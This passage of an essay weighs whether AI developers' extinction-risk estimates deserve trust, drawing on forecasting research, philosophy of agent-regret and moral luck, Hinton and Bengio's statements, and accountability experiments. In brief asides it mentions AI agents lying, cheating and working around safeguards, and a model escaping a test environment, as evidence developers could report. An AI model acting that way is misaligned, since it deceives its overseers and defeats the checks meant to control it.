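Developers are in the same position as Tetlock's specialists when they predict how governments and societies will respond over the next decade. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Both professionals and the people who listen to them find it hard to tell where the skill ends. A single p(doom) figure makes this harder, because it combines a developer's best-informed and least-informed judgements in a way that listeners can't separate.

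Experts can sometimes recognize trouble they cannot forecast. Klein considers it a mark of expertise to see that a situation is anomalous. A good doctor may realize that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease, and start a deliberate search for the cause, without knowing what is wrong. A developer who says that a new model's behavior is unlike anything in earlier models is making that kind of judgement. It can be well founded even if the developer's estimate of the probability of extinction is not.

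### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. American test flights crossed the Pacific, whereas missiles in a war would have flown over the Arctic, so the engineers had to infer wartime accuracy from tests under different conditions. Those who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them and were fairly uncertain. People in the missile program who only used the figures were the most confident. Outsiders who distrusted the program, or who were committed to a rival technology, were very uncertain. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) presents this pattern as a curve, with uncertainty high among the people closest to a technology and those furthest from it, and lowest among those in between.

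If AI follows the same pattern, the executives who sell the systems, the businesses that rely on them and the officials who buy them are in the trough. Developers would be less sure than these people that the systems are safe, and would have better reasons for their doubts, which is a point in favor of listening to them. But MacKenzie's pattern is about how certain people are, not how afraid they are. Someone who knows how little anyone understands about these systems should also hesitate to predict what a superintelligence would do. The pattern supports a developer who says "we don't know whether we can control this" much more than one who is confident of disaster.

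Developers can also be in MacKenzie's certainty trough. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he helped produce knowledge about capabilities, but he presumably relied on other people's work for much of what he believed about alignment or an intelligence explosion. That would make him a user of knowledge on those questions, and MacKenzie argues that users are apt to be too sure. Hubinger produces knowledge about alignment, and he used the hedged phrase "not clearly on track" on that subject.

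Other research suggests that people close to the work aren't always more aware of its flaws. Lahsen (2005), in *Seductive Simulations?*, observed and interviewed climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found it hard to separate producers of knowledge from users, and concluded that modelers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their own models' shortcomings. In a passage that Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006) reprinted, meteorologists who wanted to validate the models complained that the modelers had a "fortress mentality".

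Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that as scientists come to share data, methods and collaborators, they trust one another's findings more and feel more certain, while genuine replication becomes less likely. AI developers share all of these within a company, and some of them between companies, so they could become too certain that AI is safe or that it is deadly.

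It is therefore unclear which side of the trough a given developer is on, but a listener can learn something by asking what exactly the developer is unsure about. People who produced a result can usually name the assumptions that might be wrong and the test they would run next, while people who have only accepted the conclusion usually can't.

### Can p(doom) inform policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

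Forecasters can estimate some risks from similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide almost no evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters can also use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often a catastrophic one should occur. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, and the estimates of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accuracy) differ by orders of magnitude.

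These guesses are stated as probabilities, just as better-founded estimates are. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, mocks the blogger Scott Alexander's estimates of one in five to one in three for making extinction by AI more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. But the odds on Rubio come from a betting market, where people can draw on many past nominations and will lose money in 2028 if they are wrong.

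Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't make up for being unable to explain a number, because it can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%, even if the truth is one in a million. F is better, but the two differ only on rare events, and even there the difference hardly affects their scores. If G's floor is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two common scoring rules. With a floor of 1%, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

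Those totals assume that F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and something like a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, though no human forecaster has a record that long either. The argument is strong against anyone who claims to distinguish 1% from one in a million, but weaker against Hubinger's figure. If someone habitually said 10% about things whose real chance was 1%, a hundred such forecasts would show it, because about one would come true instead of ten. But skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections, who still would not persuade many people that aliens were about to land.

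A figure near 10% can also come from ignorance. Someone evenly torn between 0.01% and 10% has an average estimate of about 5%, which is half the higher figure but 500 times the lower one. That average may be the right number for calculating expected losses, but a listener can't distinguish it from a 5% estimate made on good grounds. Listeners also differ over what counts as a high number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

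Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, because a liberal state must justify limiting people's freedom. They say governments should prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The objection seems right. Their principle about freedom requires governments to justify restrictions, but it does not reduce the risk.

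Another commenter pointed out that a p(doom) figure already includes some guess about how people will respond. If astronomers were sure that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they could put the risk near zero, but someone would still have to prepare the deflection. A forecaster's p(doom) might similarly be low because they expect governments to act. An official who did nothing because of that estimate would remove one of the reasons it was low.

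Cotra is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but she has considerable sympathy for their position on policy. She compares science to a court, which refuses to hear rumors even though rumors are sometimes true. Such rules slow everyone down, but they let people with different starting assumptions and conflicting interests agree on some facts. She fears that governments that relaxed the link between policy and science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

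Her disagreement is about time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and a scientific consensus took roughly another eighty years. Cotra thinks that AI may not allow such a delay and that the conservative rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed". One weakness of the example is that people remember Arrhenius because he was right, while plenty of speculative warnings from his time came to nothing. He also published a calculation that others could repeat and correct, which nobody can do with a gut feeling that the risk is 10%.

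Cotra hopes evidence can accumulate quickly enough to support serious technical standards. People once debated whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet. Now there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete a task. A reader asked how likely she thought consensus was to come in time, but her essay gives no figure.

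Developers could help most by reporting what they are well placed to know. Gold wants them to stop giving percentages but accepts that they should warn people and explain how things could go wrong. The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 could point to cold weather and damaged seals without giving the odds of an explosion. A developer can likewise report that a model escaped from a test, that a safety method stopped working on the newest system, or that the company has no plan for the next one. Each of these reports would be evidence of danger even if the developer's p(doom) were worthless, and an outside examiner with access to the company's records could check them. Giving examiners that access would arguably meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, since knowing how these systems behave would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

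## Agent-regret and moral luck

An outside examiner with full access to a company's records could learn everything the developers wrote down about a model's escape from its test environment, but might be less troubled by the escape because the examiner didn't build the model. Critics who make the debunking argument suspect that this difference in feeling, rather than any difference in knowledge, explains much of the developers' alarm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a feeling of this kind in his 1976 essay "Moral Luck", and philosophers have argued ever since about whether it makes sense.

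### The lorry driver

Williams imagines a lorry driver who kills a child who has darted into the road. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, adds that the driver is sober and attentive, his speed is safe and his lorry is in good repair, so he is not at fault. Everyone who hears about the accident is sorry that the child died, but the driver feels something more because he killed the child. He wants to apologize to the parents and do something for them himself, and he would not be satisfied if an insurance fund paid them instead.

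Williams called this feeling agent-regret. It is the painful regret of a person whose own action caused harm, even without fault. People easily confuse it with three other feelings, which Sussman distinguishes roughly as follows:

| Feeling | Who can fittingly feel it | Does it involve a belief that one was at fault? | What it focuses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Anyone, including a bystander | No | The bad event |
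| Agent-regret | The person who caused the harm | No | Having caused it |
| Remorse | A wrongdoer | Yes | The wrongful act |
| Guilt | A wrongdoer | Yes | Oneself, and what one deserves |

Agent-regret can be devastating. Wojtowicz's *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* discusses a real woman, under the name Patricia, whose story appeared in *The New Yorker*. The sun blinded her while she was driving, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. She spent time in a hospital's suicide unit and wrote to the state's attorney asking him to put her away. She was annoyed when friends called it "just an accident", because she felt they were denying she had done anything. Wojtowicz treats her as faultless for the sake of argument, though the facts are less clear. Her distress shows how much it matters to her that she killed someone, but it is not evidence of how often drivers blinded by the sun hit people.

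Friends who comfort such a driver tell him he has nothing to blame himself for, yet they would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on. Williams thought it would be "a kind of insanity" never to feel agent-regret, because someone who felt none would have to disown everything they did unintentionally.

### Moral luck and Gauguin

Agent-regret is puzzling because many people believe that nobody deserves praise or blame for what they can't control. In a passage that The Information Philosopher reproduces, Williams describes this as the view that whatever comes about by luck "is no proper object of moral assessment". In practice, people constantly judge one another by results. Thomas Nagel replied to Williams at the same symposium, and Nagel (1976), in *Moral luck*, says that moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though much of what we judge them for depends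 on factors beyond their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* lists the four kinds he identified:

- Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out. Two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and only one of them meets a child in the road.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Nagel's example is a man who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly in Argentina, but who might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed.
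- Constitutive luck is luck in one's character, such as having an irritable temperament.
- Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine what a person chooses and does.

If one of two equally able students joins an AI company and the other models the weather, the difference may be due to circumstantial luck, but only the first has a frontier system to feel responsible for. Whether that system later does harm may be a matter of resultant luck.

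Williams's other famous example is loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin. His Gauguin is reasonably happy living with his family and feels some responsibility towards them, but he abandons them to paint in Tahiti. He can't know beforehand whether he has the talent to become a great painter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that Williams uses the story to argue that even rational justification is partly a matter of luck. On this view, Gauguin's choice is justified if he becomes a great painter, but not if he paints for years and the pictures are bad. An injury on the voyage would not show whether the choice was justified, because nobody would learn whether he had the talent. Even if he succeeds, his family may still have a fair complaint against him.

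Some developers have made a similar bet. They believe that careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do, and only the outcome can show whether they were right to take part. They are risking everyone's lives, and if the worst happens nobody will be left to regret it. But having so much at stake doesn't give them any extra information. Gauguin had every reason to care whether he was talented, but caring didn't affect his talent. If his stake affected his judgement, it could easily have made him overconfident, because believing in his gift made leaving easier. Developers who want to keep building have the same motive to think the danger is low.

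### Does agent-regret make sense?

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, considers two truck drivers who, unlike Williams's driver, are slightly at fault. Both have put off having their brakes checked, which makes an accident 10% more likely. One kills a child, has nightmares and can't drive for weeks. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident in the paper, has his brakes fixed and carries on as usual. Wolf thinks the two deserve equal blame because they were equally careless. Yet she would be appalled if the first driver reacted as calmly as the second, and would suspect a psychological problem if the second reacted like the first.

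Wolf explains this by a virtue she can't find a name for, which is taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences beyond one's share of the fault. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase they broke even if it is unclear whether they were to blame. She sees it as partly a kind of generosity and partly a healthy acceptance that people affect one another in ways they can't control.

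Sussman objects that Wolf does not explain why this virtue concerns the harm people do more than the harm they fail to prevent. That is a serious gap, because failing to act also has consequences that nobody can foresee or control. A talented engineer who could have made AI safer but chose another career has also affected what happens. Sussman also complains that Wolf removes self-reproach from agent-regret, leaving only a sorrow that the driver's family might share. This complaint seems less fair, because Wolf thinks guilt and agent-regret blend into a single feeling when someone is partly at fault.

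David Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, accepts agent-regret but rejects moral luck. He distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. People are responsible for their own actions whether or not they admit it, and nobody alive can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves by claiming to be. What Enoch calls penumbral agency falls between these cases. It covers the actions of one's country or young children, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. People are not automatically responsible for these, but they can become responsible by taking responsibility, and sometimes they have a duty to do so. The lorry driver has such a duty. He has it because of luck, but luck affects most duties. For example, a passer-by acquires a duty to help by happening upon an injured stranger.

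Enoch's account explains what the driver should do better than what he should feel. Sussman thinks that it misdescribes the experience by leaving out self-reproach, and that apologizing for one's country is closer to shame combined with acting as a guarantor for someone else.

The philosopher Jordan MacKenzie (2017) argues in *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* that it is a mistake to ask in isolation whether agent-regret is rational. She compares it to embarrassment. A guest arrives at a black-tie wedding in jeans and a ripped T-shirt because the airline lost his luggage. He apologizes, and the couple tell him not to worry. Everyone knows the airline was at fault, but the rules of etiquette still make his apology appropriate. MacKenzie argues that people also have an unwritten practice for coping with bad luck, in which whoever caused the harm takes the role of the "bad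 guy". After a fatal road accident, this gives grieving parents someone to be angry with and perhaps eventually forgive, and it gives the driver a way to regain his standing among other people.

Wojtowicz replies that this treats a faultless person too much like a wrongdoer. To earn forgiveness, the driver would have to repent of acceptable driving, or pretend to. The parents might forget that he was only playing a role and come to hate him as careless or malicious. Jordan MacKenzie had argued that nobody needs to be confused, because a social practice can give the driver a new role without making him blameworthy, much as another practice gives a five-dollar bill its value. But grieving people may find it much harder to separate a person from a role than to remember what money is, so Wojtowicz's objection is a serious one in practice.

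Sussman explains agent-regret in terms of conflict. The lorry driver was an innocent threat. If stopping the lorry by force had been the only way to save the child's life, she or another motorist would have been entitled to do it, even if that killed the driver. Bad luck turned blameless people into enemies, and when the driver apologizes and the parents tell him there is nothing to forgive, both sides acknowledge that the conflict is over.

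One difficulty is that this account requires someone to make peace with, yet it would be strange for the driver to feel nothing even if the child had no living relatives. Human extinction would be the extreme case, since it would leave nobody to offer or accept an apology. But Sussman's idea applies before any harm occurs, because the lorry is already a threat as it approaches. If AI is likely to kill people, its developers may already be threatening everyone else, however good their intentions. Whether they are depends on how dangerous AI is, which is the point in dispute.

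### Regretting something that hasn't happened

The lorry driver looks back on a death, whereas developers fear a catastrophe that may never come. Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, argues that people can regret future events, but only those they see as settled. Someone may regret that a friend who has died will never make another birthday call. By contrast, a smoker who expects to regret a cigarette is predicting regret rather than feeling it.

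A developer who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10% would be mistaken to regret it as if it had already happened, but she can regret the risk. On Richardson's account, people have grounds for regret when things are worse, in terms of something they value, than they might have been. If the developer's work has created a 10% chance of extinction, everyone has already been exposed to that risk, even if the catastrophe never comes. Wolf's lucky driver could likewise regret having endangered people on a journey that ended safely.

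That comparison also suggests that agent-regret may be the wrong name for what some developers feel. Someone who knowingly goes on creating a serious risk is not like Williams's faultless driver. Guilt may be more fitting, unless the work is justified, for example because it reduces the overall danger. A safety researcher has a better claim to that defense than someone whose work only makes models more capable.

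Both feelings are fitting only if the risk is real. Richardson holds that regret fits when it represents the situation accurately and concerns something the person values. If AI poses almost no danger, developers have almost nothing to regret. They would have to establish the danger before they could show that their regret was fitting, so they can't use the regret as a reason to think the danger is high.

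Richardson, following the philosopher Bennett Helm, gives the example of a gardener who fears a predicted frost because she is growing tomatoes. A neighbor who grows nothing may hear the same forecast without fear. Neither is mistaken, because fear depends partly on what a person values. But the gardener would be mistaken to conclude that having tomatoes outside made frost more likely.

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson disputes that the lorry driver's regret is fitting, because he thinks regret functions to make people change how they act, and a careful driver has nothing to change. Richardson answers that regret may have no single function and that people often feel it when there is nothing to change. Jacobson's objection doesn't apply to developers, because they can still change what they build. Regret about a risk may be more useful than regret about an accident, since it can come in time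 to prevent the harm.

### Two engineers with the same data

Suppose Ruth has spent three years building an AI system and Omar has never worked on it. The company gives them both the complete test records, including everything Ruth noticed while building the system, even her hunches. They are equally able and started with the same general views about AI. Each concludes that the system has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe.

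Ruth can reasonably feel much worse about this than Omar does. She may lie awake and believe that she in particular ought to do something. If Enoch is right, she may have a duty to take responsibility for consequences she can't control, and *Responsibility beyond Control* argues that people can do so in advance. Boll (2024), in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, notes that philosophers have recently asked whether the same holds for the results of AI systems. Ruth may also want stronger evidence than Omar before telling anyone the system is safe, because people will rely on her word and a mistake would be partly hers.

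But the fact that she built the system is no reason to raise her estimate from 3% to 10%. Whether it escapes human control depends on its design, its training and what people do with it, not on who would feel terrible afterwards. If Omar discovered that the system contained code he had written years earlier, he might feel sick, but he would have no reason to change his 3% unless he also learned something new about how the system worked.

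Ruth's feelings might make her study the records harder and find a danger that Omar missed. Once she showed him the evidence, he should revise his estimate too. Some philosophers think that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one probability, so perhaps Ruth could settle on 4% and Omar on 2%. But having built the system would not be a reason for her to choose the higher figure. Her concern could also change the real probability, but it would most likely lower it, because she would work harder to prevent a catastrophe.

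Ruth and Omar may also differ in when they would warn the public. Suppose that for Omar, keeping quiet before a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as the trouble that speaking up would cause him. He should then speak if he puts the chance of catastrophe above 5%. For Ruth, who would have helped to cause the catastrophe, keeping quiet would be 100 times as bad as the trouble of speaking up, so she should speak above 1%. If both put the chance at 3%, Ruth warns the public and Omar stays silent. A journalist who hears only Ruth could easily conclude that builders think the danger is greater than outsiders do, although she and Omar gave the same estimate.

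Sussman describes similar caution in the lorry driver. The driver knows that people tend to excuse themselves, so he can't fully trust his belief that he drove well. Withholding an apology he owed the parents would also be worse than offering one they didn't need. He should therefore apologize even if he thinks he very likely did nothing wrong, which makes his apology poor evidence that he was speeding. A developer who warns of a catastrophe may likewise think it unlikely, and a listener can find out by asking how probable the developer thinks it is.

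A real AI system has hundreds of builders, and few of them could say that it would not exist without their work. The philosopher Daniel Telech argues that Williams and others have treated agent-regret too individualistically. If a whole team can feel responsible for the same system, that feeling may lead many of its members to warn the public even when they think a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who counted the warnings would then overestimate how likely the team thinks a catastrophe is.

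### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known researchers to have expressed regret about their part in creating AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's systems. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, did foundational work in the field but does not develop frontier systems as Hubinger and Coxon do.

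In May 2023 Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work. Hinton said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Wolf imagines a driver who tells himself that thousands of others also neglect their brakes, and she finds his detachment disturbing. Hinton was less detached, since he called his reasoning an excuse. According to Metz, he used to answer questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer's remark about pursuing what is "technically sweet", but no longer did.

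Within days, Hinton played down his regret at a conference held by *MIT Technology Review*. He said that Metz had tried very hard to get him to express regrets and that he had eventually admitted to slight ones. He did not think he had made bad decisions, because it was reasonable to study neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s, when nobody could foresee how far they would go. After winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, he said he did not feel guilty of knowingly doing wrong and would do the same again in the same circumstances, but he regretted that it might turn out badly. That is close to agent-regret, except that the harm he feared had not happened.

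Hinton's estimate of the danger rested on other grounds. He told Metz that he had once expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or longer to become smarter than people, and no longer thought so. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review* he said that large language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet seemed to know far more than any one person, so they might have a better way of learning. This argument is open to dispute, but it is about machines, not Hinton. He had also worked on neural networks for decades, and spoke of regret only after changing his mind about how soon the danger might arrive. This suggests that his estimate led to his regret rather than the reverse, though the evidence is his own account of his thinking.

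A BBC headline at the end of May 2023 said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. His words in the article were milder. He said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people inside the field and that "you could say I feel lost". The BBC also reported that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realized how fast AI would develop. This regret about his priorities depends on an estimate of how fast AI is developing, because he would have less to regret if progress had been slow. Whether agent-regret or guilt would be more fitting depends on whether he should have foreseen that pace.

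Bengio's reasons for thinking AI is dangerous did not depend on these feelings. He told the BBC that armies or terrorists could misuse AI and that people might be unable to stop systems smarter than themselves. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within years or decades. A listener could reject these claims and still find his regret understandable, or accept them and think he had nothing to reproach himself for.

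### What the debunking argument gains

Philosophical work on agent-regret supports the critics' claim that developers feel responsible. Even people who have done nothing wrong can fittingly feel responsible, so critics don't need to accuse anyone of hysteria or bad faith. This work also gives critics good reason not to infer the probability of catastrophe from the strength of a developer's dread. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a decent person who had helped create that risk might feel about as much dread at 1% as at 10%.

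But dread is some evidence against the view that the danger is negligible. At a chance of one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is eight, and a developer who believed that figure would have little reason for dread. If developers would feel the same dread at one in a billion, either the feeling has distorted their estimates or they are ignoring their estimates.

These philosophers give critics little help in showing that such distortion occurs. The lorry driver can feel agent-regret without being mistaken about his speed or what happened to the child, and Ruth can feel worse than Omar without misjudging the risk. A developer's agent-regret is therefore no sign that the developer's estimate is wrong. By Vavova's standard, critics need independent evidence of distortion, which experiments on guilt may provide.

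Sussman and Jordan MacKenzie point out that people who do good by accident feel no pride comparable to the agent-regret of people who do harm by accident. Someone who accidentally knocks a child out of a truck's path is glad, but doesn't expect the parents' gratitude. A developer who feels responsible might therefore spend more time imagining how AI could kill people than how it could turn out well, and might come to think disaster more likely. However, developers intend AI's benefits and can take ordinary pride in them, so this asymmetry may not make them more pessimistic overall.

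To check whether regret has raised developers' estimates of the risk, a listener could ask them about a rival company's system as well as their own. If the two systems are equally capable and the evidence about them is equally good, affected developers should give a lower figure for the rival's system. But loyalty could hide the effect, since many developers joined their company because they thought it was safer than its rivals.

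## What having to answer to others does to judgement

Loyalty to an employer is one of several ways other people can influence what developers say about risk, and sometimes what they believe. Psychologists study a broader influence called accountability, the expectation, stated or unstated, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings or actions to others. Accountability requires an audience, so a developer who worries about a model that nobody will ever ask about feels responsible but isn't accountable in this sense. If she has to defend a safety report to a board, she is accountable even if she doesn't care about the outcome.

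Accountability can make people more careful, more agreeable or more stubborn, depending mostly on who is asking and when. Philip Tetlock, who has done much of the research, told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that it "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good". Listeners can't simply discount developers' warnings, because accountability doesn't always make people exaggerate danger.

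### Careful, agreeable or stubborn

Experimenters usually create accountability by telling people that they will have to explain their answers. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. One group learned that nobody could trace their answers to them. The others signed their names and expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this participant's politics, while others learned that he or she was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Half the people in the study wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and the other half afterwards.

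Trained scorers then rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing one side of the issue and 3 meant seeing two. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who had to answer to a stranger whose views they didn't know averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for those who answered to nobody. The people answering to a stranger seemed to be anticipating objections. People who knew the other person's politics shifted their own views in that direction instead. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, people averaged 4.8 when they answered to nobody, about 5.5 when they expected a liberal, and 4.4 when they expected a conservative.

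Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had already rated the policies. It made their thinking simpler, because they concentrated on reasons why they were right. Their thoughts scored 1.64 for complexity among those who answered to nobody and 1.39 among those who had to answer to a stranger whose views they didn't know.

These differences are modest, and even the most careful group scored well below 3. When the researchers controlled for the thoughts participants had listed in private, the shift towards the audience's view shrank but did not disappear. Some participants had apparently persuaded themselves part of the way towards their partner's view, rather than just agreeing out of politeness. In the same way, a developer who starts by agreeing aloud with colleagues could come to raise their private estimate of the risk if those colleagues are worried, or lower it if they are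 relaxed.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability reliably makes people think harder and more self-critically only under certain conditions. Before forming their views, people must learn that they will have to answer for them, and they must not know what the audience wants to hear. The audience should be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their conclusions. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to agree with it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they have done. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board.

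Public argument about AI rarely meets these conditions. Hubinger was already leading alignment science at Anthropic when his September post drew an audience of strangers. Their questions came too late to make him more careful in forming his view, and may make it harder for him to change it. The same applies to Yann LeCun, who has publicly dismissed the danger for years.

### Does it make people better calibrated?

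Tetlock and Jae Il Kim tested how accountability affects overconfidence in 1987. Participants read how real people had answered part of a personality questionnaire, predicted those people's answers to further questions, and stated how confident they were in each prediction. Some participants learned before reading that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned only after reading, and some did not have to justify them at all. Those who knew beforehand predicted more accurately and were more realistic in their confidence than the other two groups.

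Tetlock and colleagues contrast this with research in which making a task seem more important made people more overconfident. If that holds for AI, the stakes of extinction do not by themselves make anyone estimate the risk more carefully. It would help more if developers expected, before settling on an estimate, that well-informed people would question it.

Later results are mixed. Ruscio, in *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, gave 112 people a clinical prediction task. Accountability improved how well their confidence matched their performance under some conditions, but it was unrelated to accuracy. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* also found no effect on accuracy. However, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016,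 found many beneficial effects on decisions and behavior, though it cautioned that laboratory findings do not always carry over to government. Researchers at Utrecht University's Accountable Governance project gave professional regulators and students conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved their recall and stopped them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last.

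Having to answer for a judgement may do little to stop self-interest from biasing it. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability did not significantly reduce people's tendency to judge others' moral character in ways that suit their own interests.

### Answering for reasons or for results

An audience can hold people accountable for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or for whether it turned out right (outcome accountability). Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in 1996 by asking people to judge the attitudes of others. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who had to explain their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened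 outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but no guidance.

Patil and colleagues doubt that such results apply to real organizations. In the laboratory, people answering for their process usually don't know which procedures the evaluator prefers, so they have to think broadly. Employees generally do know, and can protect themselves by following an approved but inadequate procedure. People answering for their process may also have been treated with more respect in the experiments. They typically expected an interview about how they thought, whereas people answering for outcomes sometimes got only a bonus for being right.

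Outcome accountability did better in a much longer experiment. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people through a ten-month forecasting tournament with up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They used Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. The averaged forecasts of people accountable for outcomes scored 0.28, compared with 0.33 for people accountable for process and 0.30 for people accountable for both. On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who puts about 63% on the right one scores 0.28, and one who puts about 59% on it scores 0.33.

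A comparison group that was not held accountable scored 0.41, equivalent to putting a probability of about 55% on the right answer. The researchers recruited this group separately instead of randomly assigning people from the main pool, and gave it no feedback, so accountability may not explain the whole gap. One clear advantage of process accountability was that the forecasters who had to explain themselves wrote justifications that did more to improve other people's forecasts.

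Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability worked better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability worked better on simple ones, by nearly one standard deviation. Results still varied widely within each group of tasks. The paper also lists the same two group sizes, 207 and 215, for both the tournament and an unrelated experiment. This looks like a copying error and is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

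Estimating the risk from AI is a complex task, but it hardly allows for outcome accountability. Forecasters in the tournament learned how they had done about three times a month, but nobody can score an estimate of extinction in time to learn from it. Outsiders can only ask developers for their reasons, and the tournament suggests that listeners would learn more from those reasons anyway.

### When a decision could hurt someone

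Accountability can also affect how much danger people will accept. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people whether a drug was acceptable for the US market, and varied its expected benefits, its risk of side effects and whether it was already on sale. People were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable for the decision. When a new drug carried moderate or high risk, accountable people were also more likely to delay the decision, pass it to someone else, and think about the problem in complex ways, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

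Tetlock and Boettger attribute this reluctance partly to loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains, and partly to a wish to avoid blame. Victims of a new drug can point to whoever approved it, while deaths for lack of the drug are harder to trace to a decision. They are wary of calling the reluctance irrational, because an official who has to answer to victims may have good political or ethical reasons for it.

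A new AI system resembles the unapproved drug, so developers who expect to answer for its victims might hesitate to release it even if they thought it would do far more good than harm. The experimenters set the drug's risks and benefits, so their result shows that accountable people accept less risk, not that they overestimate it. Developers may similarly hesitate to release a model because they fear blame, without thinking catastrophe any more likely.

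### The threshold for a warning

Fear of blame can also determine when somebody speaks. Suppose a person privately puts the chance of a disaster at p and must either warn or keep quiet. A warning that proves to be a false alarm costs the speaker F, perhaps in ridicule or lost standing. Silence before a disaster costs M. Being right costs nothing. The expected cost of warning is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of silence is p × M. The speaker does best to warn when silence would cost more:

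p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

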